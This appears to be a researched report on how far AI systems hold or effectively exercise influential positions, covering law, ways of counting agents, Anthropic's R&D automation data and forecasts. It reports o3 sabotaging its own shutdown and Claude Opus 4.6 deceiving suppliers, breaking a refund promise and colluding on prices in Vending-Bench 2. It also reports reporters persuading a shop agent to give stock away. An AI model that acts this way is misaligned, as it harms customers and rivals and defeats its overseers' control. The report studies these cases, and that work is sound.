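In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The title "advisory member" is accurate, because the system provides analysis and technical advice but has no power to decide for the ministers. It could still become a default decision-maker if ministers stopped asking anyone else, but it isn't possible to tell from the announcement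 whether that has happened.

In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be shameful for him if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. His remark gave no AI any authority, but it suggests that at least one person with the power to hand over such a position would like to do so.

### What the law allows

Company law in many places keeps AI systems from becoming directors. Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, as *How to Count AIs* notes. British law is looser and lets one company serve as a director of another, as long as the second company has at least one human director.

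Under the British rule, an AI system could still control a directorship indirectly. A company could be the legal director and do whatever the AI tells it, which would make the company a kind of figurehead.

Directors also have duties they can't delegate. British directors must exercise independent judgment. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from staff or carefully chosen experts, but the board remains responsible for directing the company. A director may therefore read an AI's analysis and agree with it, but she risks breaching her duty if she signs everything unread, as the second minister did.

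These duties are hard to enforce. A company register shows immediately whether someone has appointed an AI as director, but not whether a human director thought before signing. Courts usually look into that only after something has gone wrong and shareholders have sued. The law is therefore far better at blocking formal holding by AI than effective holding, and it may encourage figureheads, because a company needs a human who can sign and take the blame.

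In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposes that AI systems openly serve as independent directors alongside humans, with legal duties suited to AI. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a director, must act in another's interest. Independent directors are supposed to monitor managers, but they often depend on those managers for information and may be friends with them. An AI could read every contract and has no friendships that might lead it to protect managers.

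The Kazakh regulator's objection applies here too. Human directors fulfil their duties partly because they could otherwise lose money, reputation and the right to sit on other boards. An AI has none to lose, so someone else, perhaps the company or an insurer, would have to pay when it caused harm. It may also depend on the firm that built it, just as a human director may depend on the chief executive. Still, Li's proposal would give an AI only modest power, because an AI with one seat on a board of nine would need four human allies to win a vote.

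### A company without people

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that an AI can get most of the benefits of legal standing without any change in the law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of the internal rules themselves. It has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the document that contains the company's internal rules.
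3. The agreement requires the company to act as a particular AI system determines.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The LLC is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The AI now controls what the LLC does, though it doesn't become a legal person itself. Because no owner remains who could dismiss the AI, Bayern's company would pass the tests for effective holding more clearly than any of the appointments above.

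One reply is that the last step fails, because the model LLC law that many American states have followed dissolves a company after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that private agreements can still put software in control of a company. Critics doubt that a court would enforce an arrangement that lawmakers never intended. The question is how judges would read these laws, so it may stay open until somebody brings a case.

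Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, takes the possibility seriously and wants it banned. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argues that businesses run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime, and worries that they would move to wherever regulation is weakest. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments can restrict access to American markets and to computing power, which even a company registered on a remote island would need. That reply holds only if a few countries control the computing power and are willing to cooperate.

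Bayern's argument has limited bearing on a forecast of influential positions. A company without members could run a small online business, but nobody would have to appoint it as a central banker, and most large companies have shareholders who would need to agree to leave. The argument does show that software could hold wealth, which may be another form of influence.

### One holder or a hundred

One model might advise the chief executives of 100 companies. It could hold no posts, one or 100, depending first on its role in each company. If the executives treat it as an adviser, it holds none. If all 100 executives are figureheads, AI holds 100 posts, though the model may count as only one holder.

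How power is used depends partly on how many agents hold it. If 100 companies each have a separate agent working for them, the agents may undercut one another's prices. A single agent that runs all 100 companies could raise prices at every one and would be close to a monopoly, even if each company still had its own office, board and human chief executive.

*How to Count AIs* proposes counting AI systems as one agent if they act together toward the same coherent set of goals, regardless of who developed them or where they run. By this rule, 100 copies of a model, each working to increase the profits of a different rival company, are 100 agents. Three models from three developers that work toward one goal could be a single agent.

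The paper separates two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects each action by an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting agents with goals of their own, so that the law can give those agents a reason to behave. The 100 companies could solve the thin problem by registering an owner for each copy, but they would still not know whether the copies were working together.

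An example with twins shows why the law needs to judge correctly whether it is dealing with one agent or two. If a court always punishes one twin for what the other does, and the guilty twin doesn't care about her sister, the punishment deters nobody. If the twins instead share their goals and care only that at least one of them succeeds, a court that treats them as separate lets one confess to everything while the other keeps the money. The court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

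Applying the rule is hard, and *How to Count AIs* lists six difficulties:

- An AI can split a task among a swarm of copies of itself.
- Models from different developers can work together.
- Updates can gradually replace every part of an agent, until it is unclear whether the old one still exists.
- Some instances run for seconds and others for years.
- A developer can copy only the model, or also its instructions and memories, and each copy may then develop differently.
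- Researchers can't read a system's goals directly and have to infer them from its behavior.

The last difficulty is probably the biggest obstacle to counting office-holders. If 100 AI-run companies raise prices in the same week, they may be coordinating, or they may have reacted separately to the same rise in energy costs.

*How to Count AIs* describes experiments that provide some evidence on whether models treat their copies as part of themselves. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instruction was to let "the machine" shut down rather than "yourself". Models that had already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy.

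The paper takes this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. If so, the copies in the 100 companies might behave more like one agent than their separate instructions suggest. But changing "yourself" to "the machine" affected only o3, and the warning about the last copy had a smaller effect. The models may also have been responding to how urgent the text sounded. A more useful test for this question would be whether copies in different companies would help one another at their owners' expense.

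Counting agents by their goals also misses the risk that they will all err or change together. A hundred copies with separate goals still share the same training, so they may all misjudge the same market on the same day. A developer's update could also change all their decisions overnight. A count of agents should therefore include the number of underlying models. A forecaster would learn more from knowing that 100 posts are held by 100 agents running on one model than from any one of those numbers.

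### Corporations for AIs to run

Because sorting AI systems by their goals is difficult, *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form that would make them sort themselves. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, which would provide thin identification.

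Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognize an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would first give the certificate to an AI manager. The manager could then grant narrower permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to $10,000 on advertising.

Thick identification would come from the manager's own interests. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold these resources. A manager could lose them by giving broad permissions to a system with different goals. The paper therefore predicts that managers would check their subordinates carefully, and that A-corps with poor checks would run out of money and disappear. The surviving A-corps would each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, so a fine or a damages claim would affect the agents that could have prevented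 the harm.

On the scale above, the AI manager of an A-corp would rank higher than an adviser because it would have legal authority to make the company's decisions without a human figurehead, although a human would own the company. If A-corps became common and large, researchers could look up who runs them instead of guessing which human executives still review the decisions they sign.

The proposal has several weaknesses as a way to count AIs. No A-corps exist, so the claim that they would settle into consistent agents is a prediction. Even if that prediction is correct, weak A-corps could do a lot of damage before they failed. *How to Count AIs* also accepts that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough, so governments would have to make A-corps compulsory.

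A register of A-corps would also count companies, and the number of companies may differ from the number of agents. If 100 A-corps had different owners but their managers shared the same goal, the register would show 100 agents, although the managers would count as one agent under the paper's own rule. The loyal twins raise the same problem. The managers could let one company take the blame and go bankrupt while the other 99 kept operating.

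A-corps would cover business but not government. An AI could make the decisions of a minister, a judge or a central banker without a company, property or a certificate, as long as the official signs them. Anyone counting AI's share of public offices would therefore still have to find out whether the official could have refused.

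## How much deciding AI does now

Nobody has measured how many of the world's influential positions AI systems effectively hold. Most figures measure the work AI does rather than the decisions it makes. The closest thing to a measure of AI's share of leading roles covers only one company, Anthropic, which first published it in September 2026.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The index estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its model Claude carries out, and how independently. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, it uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. The top three levels matter most here:

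- **AL3:** Claude collaborates. It can do large parts of a task while a person directs it closely.
- **AL4:** Claude "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** Claude finds the problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, so collaboration made up roughly two-thirds of the total. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

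Suppose the training of a new model slows down. At AL4, an engineer asks Claude to find out why, and it runs the tests and prepares a fix under her supervision. She chose the problem and can reject the fix. At AL5, Claude would notice the slowdown and apply the fix itself. "Leads" therefore means leading a task. Claude settles many of the details, but a person still has the job of deciding which tasks are worth doing.

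The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposed a way to track the automation of AI research. (O\*NET is an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks.) Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, then used its own judgment to rate how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. Anthropic applied the scale to its internal records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and had its own models do the rating.

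That method has some problems. Claude may rate its own work too generously, or miss the same things when rating a task as when doing it. Written records also leave out many decisions. If two researchers decide over lunch to drop a project, the rater may see only the hundred tasks that Claude completed on the project they kept. Anthropic's staff build AI agents, so they probably delegate more to AI than people at a bank or a ministry would.

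The index could also rise while people keep leading every task they already led. If people lead all 100 tasks in February, and by August they still lead those 100 while Claude leads 35 new ones that nobody had time for before, Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26 percent. Anthropic's real figure probably reflects both new work and work that people used to lead.

Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access to its systems and data as its employees have.

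### Who makes the important research choices

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ended in late October 2026, supports a modest reading of the 26 percent. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. METR did see signs that such contributions could soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own."

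Both findings can be right, because AI can lead a quarter of the tasks without leading any of the most important ones. But readers can't check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the published version. METR acknowledged that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, where somebody has already chosen the goal, from research, which includes deciding what to do. Research is more relevant to influential positions. In one test, Anthropic compared Claude's proposal for the next step in a research project with a human's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's proposal matched the human's in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Other summaries say Claude's proposal was better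 in these cases, which would be a much stronger result. Either way, the test measures the quality of Claude's suggestions, and researchers are still free to ignore good ones.

Staff surveys don't settle how much AI contributes either. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, whereas METR estimated that model progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. These measures differ because people can write code much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. But METR also warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that earlier research found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. If employees misjudge how much time AI saves them, they may also misjudge how many of their decisions it makes.

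### How closely people supervise agents

According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents together worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, make a decision or approve something.

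The waiting suggests that people still control many of the steps, but it is a poor measure of how much they decide. An agent may wait two hours because its user is comparing three designs, or because she is in a meeting and will click "approve" as soon as she gets back. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI is a better sign of human involvement, and it grew from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

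People can't follow everything the agents do. About 30,000 of them were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second automated system looks for problems afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Software then selects about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, for people to see.

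Most of these billion decisions are tiny, such as which file to open, so their number is weak evidence of how much power AI has. Choosing what to send to a human is closer to an influential role, because it resembles sorting complaints in the city described earlier. Anthropic's staff can change the sorting rules, but they depend on the system to show them when the rules have failed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents, many of them in the company's programming tool Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Instead of approving every step, they seem to have paid closer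 attention to the steps that went wrong. Approval counts alone would have suggested that they had stopped supervising.

Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and only 14 percent were for planning or exploring. So in most sessions, people seem to decide roughly what they want before they bring in the agent, though it may still make important design choices as it builds.

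Anthropic's Economic Index covers work outside programming. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic classed just over half of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation, meaning that the person and the model work together. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, most use was automated. But a business can automate the processing of 10,000 invoices without handing over any important decision, so we can't infer AI's share of influential positions from the share of use that is automated.

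### Claude runs a shop

In an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

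By the tests in the previous section, Claudius effectively held the manager's job, since its choices became the shop's choices, but it did the job badly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

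Claudius also became confused about being an AI. Around April 1 it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A human manager this confused about who she was would probably lose her job, but Anthropic let Claudius continue because it was running an experiment.

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and costs, and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a checklist that Claudius had to follow before quoting a price or a delivery date.

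Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. Seymour ran on the same kind of model as Claudius and was about as prone to pleasing people, so its supervision added little control.

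Customers less friendly to the project did more damage. The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025. Over a few weeks, reporters persuaded the agent through chat to give everything away, and it bought a PlayStation 5 as "marketing". They then used forged documents to convince it that a board had removed Seymour from power. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. An AI that holds a position can thus lose control of it to anyone who learns how to persuade it.

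### Simulated businesses

A simulation lets researchers run the same business many times. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over a long period. Each model got five attempts, and the researchers measured its net worth at the end of each.

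Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a human, though only one human played, and only once. Despite the good average, the risk of failure was higher than most owners would accept in a manager. The model's worst attempt ended with $476, less than it had started with. In another attempt, a model misread the situation, tried to close the business and wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a crime.

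In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average final balance of $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026, but Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

Opus 4.6 earned part of its money in ways that a real company could be sued for. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its final balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it made false claims to suppliers about its other offers to get lower prices. In a version where several models competed, it arranged with rivals to keep prices up. Some of this behavior may come from the instructions, and the model may have recognized that it was playing a game. Still, AI shopkeepers in 2025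 failed mostly by being too nice, and by 2026 a model that was better at business had begun to cheat.

Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared AI with human executives more directly in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024). Their 344 participants, who included students and senior executives of a South Asian bank, each ran a company in a simulation of the American car industry. They set prices and chose products round by round, and a virtual board could fire them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game.

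GPT-4o beat the human participants on most measures, including profit and market share. But the virtual board fired it sooner than it fired the best students, because it pursued growth aggressively and responded badly to sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. The best students kept their strategies more flexible.

GPT-4o is much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well AI would play today. Its other limits would apply to any model. Players saw their profit after every round, whereas a real chief executive may wait years to learn whether a factory was a mistake. She also has to persuade employees, lenders and politicians, none of whom appeared in the simulation. The results show that AI can make a company's decisions when somebody has already defined the choices and how the results are scored.

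### Company boards and shareholder votes

In boardrooms, AI mostly helps people prepare for meetings. In April 2026, the British bank Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in London's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Its directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyze material before meetings. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Pippa Begg, who runs the board software company Board Intelligence, as saying that giving an AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap," though she said one might someday interrupt a meeting to disagree.

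Board Intelligence, Pippa Begg's company, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Of the directors, 49 percent said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make as AI improves. A board may be doing this because it wants to hand over more decisions or because it wants to keep them all, and the figure doesn't show whether AI has made any of these decisions. Board Intelligence also sells AI to boards, so its respondents may be more interested in the subject than their peers.

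Nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardized AI in board work, according to a July 2026 publication by the consulting firm Deloitte, cited in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026). Individual directors may use it anyway, and a company without a policy would have little idea how often.

Jørgensen, who works for Board Intelligence, argues that AI could make directors more powerful. Directors meet only a few times a year and rely on managers for information, so a director who can analyze the company's figures herself is harder to mislead. This is plausible, and she gains independence if she uses the AI to test the managers' claims. But if she has it shorten 400 pages of board papers to four and reads nothing else, the AI decides which problems she knows about.

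Some directors clearly use AI in the first way, inviting objections and then deciding for themselves. Birchall reports that a director at a company that often buys others asks AI to argue against every deal, and that one chief executive has it play a hostile investor.

Other boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. This comes closer to deciding. If a board of eight splits four to four and has agreed to follow the AI, the AI settles the matter even though it has no vote. But the directors may only want another argument, and if it changes one director's mind, she still makes the decision. The reports don't show which happened. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given an AI a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon." SKAI, the Kazakh system described earlier, remains on its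 board as a pilot.

AI may gain influence more easily through shareholder votes, because big investors have to vote on far more proposals than their staff can study. They have long bought recommendations from specialized firms called proxy advisers. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. It would instead use Proxy IQ, its own AI platform, to analyze data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers.

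JPMorgan's portfolio managers can reject Proxy IQ's recommendations. Whether they do matters because the business manages trillions of dollars and its votes can help remove a director or block a merger. If the managers nearly always follow Proxy IQ, AI will have taken over a role that outside advisers used to hold, and the managers' own influence may not have changed much.

Research on traditional proxy advisers shows how one could measure an AI adviser's influence on votes. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Malenko and Shen studied recommendations on executive pay by ISS, the largest adviser. ISS looked more closely at companies whose returns had fallen below a cutoff, so companies just below it were more likely to get a negative recommendation than nearly identical companies just above it. Comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced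 shareholder support for the pay plans by about 25 percentage points. Nobody has published a similar estimate for an AI adviser, but researchers could potentially make one for Proxy IQ if JPMorgan opened its records.

### Governments and courts

Officials have used AI to write laws as well as to summarize documents. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the text without changing it or telling his 35 colleagues where it came from. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it had become law.

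ChatGPT wrote every word of that ordinance, but Rosário picked the problem and the solution, and the council could have voted no. The case would count as 100 percent AI in a measure of drafting and close to zero in a measure of who decided the policy. The case also shows that the people who formally decide may not know an AI was involved, so a survey of the council would have missed the AI's role.

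Whoever drafts a document has more influence over it when the instructions are vague. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and that a presenter had told employees it could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. A regulation on aircraft maintenance contains hundreds of small choices, such as how often a mechanic must inspect a part. If officials specify these choices, Gemini only puts them into words, but if they specify only the topic and then skim the draft, Gemini makes many of the choices itself, even though the department formally issues the regulation.

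One of the best tests of how much people rely on algorithms comes from courts, although the algorithm was much simpler than today's AI. Judges in many American counties see a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), studied nearly 1,900 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the score only in randomly chosen cases.

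In the Dane County experiment, seeing the algorithm's score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. A survey of how many courts use the algorithm would still have counted the county as a user, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that software was deciding who goes to jail. The experiment covers only one county, and its result may not carry over to a language model that writes a persuasive ten-page opinion. But it tested whether the algorithm changed decisions, and studies of boardrooms and ministries lack that kind of evidence.

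### Would people accept AI leaders?

In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favor. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, but 69 percent of respondents in Britain and 60 percent in the United States opposed the idea.

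The question combined two proposals, so someone who merely wants fewer politicians could answer yes without having any opinion of AI. Two years earlier, the same university had asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only about a quarter were in favor. The difference doesn't show that trust doubled, because the questions were different and the later survey also covered other countries.

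Voters have been much less enthusiastic about candidates who would let AI guide their decisions. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott ran in Brighton with an AI version of himself, AI Steve, that would talk to constituents and help determine his votes. He received 179 votes and came last. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor that year and promised to let a chatbot make all the decisions. He got 327 votes, about 3 percent. Both men were unknown candidates who would probably have lost without AI, so the results suggest only that the idea was not popular enough to get them elected.

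Executives seem more willing to imagine giving up their own jobs. The online education company edX surveyed 800 senior executives in 2023, and 49 percent of the chief executives among them said that AI should automate or replace "most" or "all" of their role. In a 2025 survey of 300 American executives for the software company SAP, 44 percent said they would override a decision they had already planned if AI gave them a reason to, and 38 percent would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. Both companies sell products that benefit from interest in AI. Executives who would trust AI with "business decisions" may also be thinking of routine purchases rather than major decisions such as mergers.

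AI can't hold positions openly unless people accept it in them, but acceptance matters less when AI in effect holds a position by making the decisions of the person who officially has it. In Porto Alegre, text written by ChatGPT became law without anyone having to accept an AI lawmaker.

### Tracing who settled each decision

A proper measurement would start from decisions rather than from tasks, tools or opinions. Researchers could list the consequential decisions that a set of large companies and governments made in one year, such as mergers, budgets, senior appointments and new regulations. They would then draw a random sample and work out who settled each one, as Dahl did in New Haven. For each decision they would need to find out:

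1. Who put the question on the agenda, and who chose the options.
2. What the AI recommended, and what the people involved preferred before they saw it.
3. Whether anyone changed the recommendation, and whether the change affected the outcome.
4. Whether the person who signed could realistically have overruled the AI.

Most organizations don't record what people prefer before showing them the AI's answer, so their agreement with it is as hard to interpret as the transport minister's 98 percent approval rate. Asking officials to write down a provisional choice first would take a few minutes per decision.

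Unlike records, experiments could show how much an AI's advice changes decisions. One method is to withhold the advice at random, as in Dane County, but this works only while people can still decide without it. If they no longer can, the auditor's secret swaps from the earlier example would reveal more.

The sample also has to suit the question. If researchers trace 400 decisions and find that AI settled 40, its share is 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But suppose 20 of the 400 decisions, all about the same size, account for half the money at stake. Misjudging who settled one of those 20 would shift AI's share of the money by 2.5 points, ten times as much as it would shift AI's share of the decisions. Researchers would therefore have to sample the biggest decisions more heavily and study them more carefully, and these are the decisions that companies and governments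 are least willing to open to outsiders.

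## Forecasts of AI in leading positions

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of AI's share of the world's influential positions. Forecasters have instead predicted single events, such as the first large company with an AI chief executive or the first AI in Congress. Few people have made these predictions, and their answers may depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### A company run by AI

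Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In *When will the first company with a market cap above the given figures ...*, will_aldred (2024) asked when the first company above a given market cap (the total value of its shares) would be "openly run by an AI CEO". In September 2025, the combined forecast of 18 people was August 2050 for a company worth more than $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth more than $1 trillion.

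These dates are medians, so the forecasters together thought an earlier date was as likely as a later one. The range around them is very wide. In about December 2024, when the median for one of the two company sizes was July 2057, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance that the event would happen by May 2034 and a 21 percent chance that it would not happen before 2100.

Richard Ren and Adam Khoja, who write the blog AI and Its Consequences, expect AI to run companies much sooner. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025), they gave a 65 percent chance that AI would be mainly responsible for running a successful business by the end of 2028. The business must have at least 10 human employees, revenue above $10 million a year, and a dependence on long-term relations with business partners, which excludes most apps and social media platforms. AI systems must manage its operations, people and projects,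 in a role at least "substantially equivalent to a CEO". A credible statement from the owner would be enough to settle the question.

They gave a 75 percent chance to "a $100 billion company fully operated by AIs" by the end of 2035. AI would in practice do all the economically valuable work in such a company, including management and legal compliance. The company could still employ people as figureheads or because the law required it, but only if firing them all would have very little effect on its value.

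The 2028 forecast is about a fairly small business where people work under AI management, and the 2035 forecast is about a giant one that no longer needs people. An AI could meet the conditions of either forecast without a formal title, so both are about AI holding positions in effect, whether or not it holds them officially.

Ren and Khoja also gave a 70 percent chance that one person would found and operate a company worth at least $1 billion by the end of 2029. On Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events, *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* stood at 37 percent in April 2025, with about 39 traders, even though its deadline is ten years later. The estimate may be lower partly because the market requires the company to trade on a New York stock exchange, and many start-ups stay private for years. A one-person company doesn't necessarily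 add to AI's share of positions, because a founder who directs a thousand AI agents and can overrule them still holds the top job.

### "Openly" against "de facto"

Ren and Khoja give a 75 percent chance that by 2035 AI will do all the work of a company 100 times as large as the smaller Metaculus company. Yet that date is 15 years before the Metaculus median for an AI chief executive at the smaller company. Ren and Khoja may expect faster progress, but they also don't require the company to admit that an AI is in charge, whereas the Metaculus question does.

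Companies may keep a human chief executive in name because they need someone to take the blame and because customers and lenders prefer to deal with a person. If that chief executive signed whatever an AI proposed, the company could satisfy Ren and Khoja's conditions but would not count toward the Metaculus question.

The difference in wording alone could explain the whole gap. Suppose the Metaculus forecasters agreed that there was a 75 percent chance of AI running a company de facto by the mid-2030s, but saw only a one-in-three chance that any such company would openly name the AI as its chief executive by then. They would put the chance of an openly named AI chief executive at 25 percent (0.75 × 1/3), which is almost exactly what Metaculus showed for May 2034.

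The pace of AI progress could also explain it. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2030 at 49 percent, and before 2031 at 57 percent. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Someone who expects AGI in about 2030 but doesn't expect an AI to serve openly as chief executive until 2050 must think that law, trust and habit will delay this by about 20 years.

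Other forecasts would leave little or no time for such a delay. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

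Under the institute's very demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Such an AI could presumably do most of a chief executive's work. An expert who expects both AGI and an AI openly serving as chief executive in 2050 therefore doesn't expect the openness requirement to add any delay.

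The word could account for anything from almost none of the gap to all of it. A forecasting site could measure the word's effect by asking the same people about both versions, with the same company size and deadline. If they gave the de facto version a 60 percent chance and the open version 15 percent, openness alone would account for the 45-point difference.

### AI in political office

Forecasts of AI holding high political office are low. Manifold's *Will an AI hold a high national office in the United States* stood at 4 percent in July 2025, for an AI doing so by January 1, 2040. The question covers 546 positions: the president, the vice president, both houses of Congress and the Supreme Court. To count, the AI must make decisions autonomously, and American law must recognize it as eligible and give it the powers of the office.

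The question covers only cases where an AI holds an office both formally and effectively. Albania's Diella would not count even if Albania's offices were included, because it has a title but no ministerial powers. An AI that decided every vote of an American senator would not count either, because the senator would still hold the office.

Manifold's market *Will AI become president by 2060* stood at 8 percent in March 2026. The US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and a US resident for at least 14 years. The last regular inauguration before the deadline is in January 2057. If an AI's age counts from the day it first ran, an eligible AI would have to have been running by January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The country could amend its constitution, but Idaho and Utah have recently passed bills declaring that AI is not a legal person.

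Both percentages are probably too high, partly because traders have little reason to correct them. At 4 percent, a trader who is certain that no AI will hold high office can pay 96 units of play money to receive 100 in 2040. That is a return of about 0.3 percent a year, less than she can usually earn on a question that closes next month. Only about six people had traded on the first question and five on the second.

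In June 2026, AI Digest's timeline contained 125 forecasts, none of them about an AI chief executive or an AI in public office. A few covered changes that might come first. Forecasters gave a 54 percent chance that some country would grant legal rights to nonhuman entities by 2040, and a 55 percent chance that more than half of households in a developed country would use an AI assistant for daily decisions by about 2031. Legal rights would not make an AI eligible for office, though, just as companies' legal rights do not allow them to become president.

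### What disempowerment surveys measure

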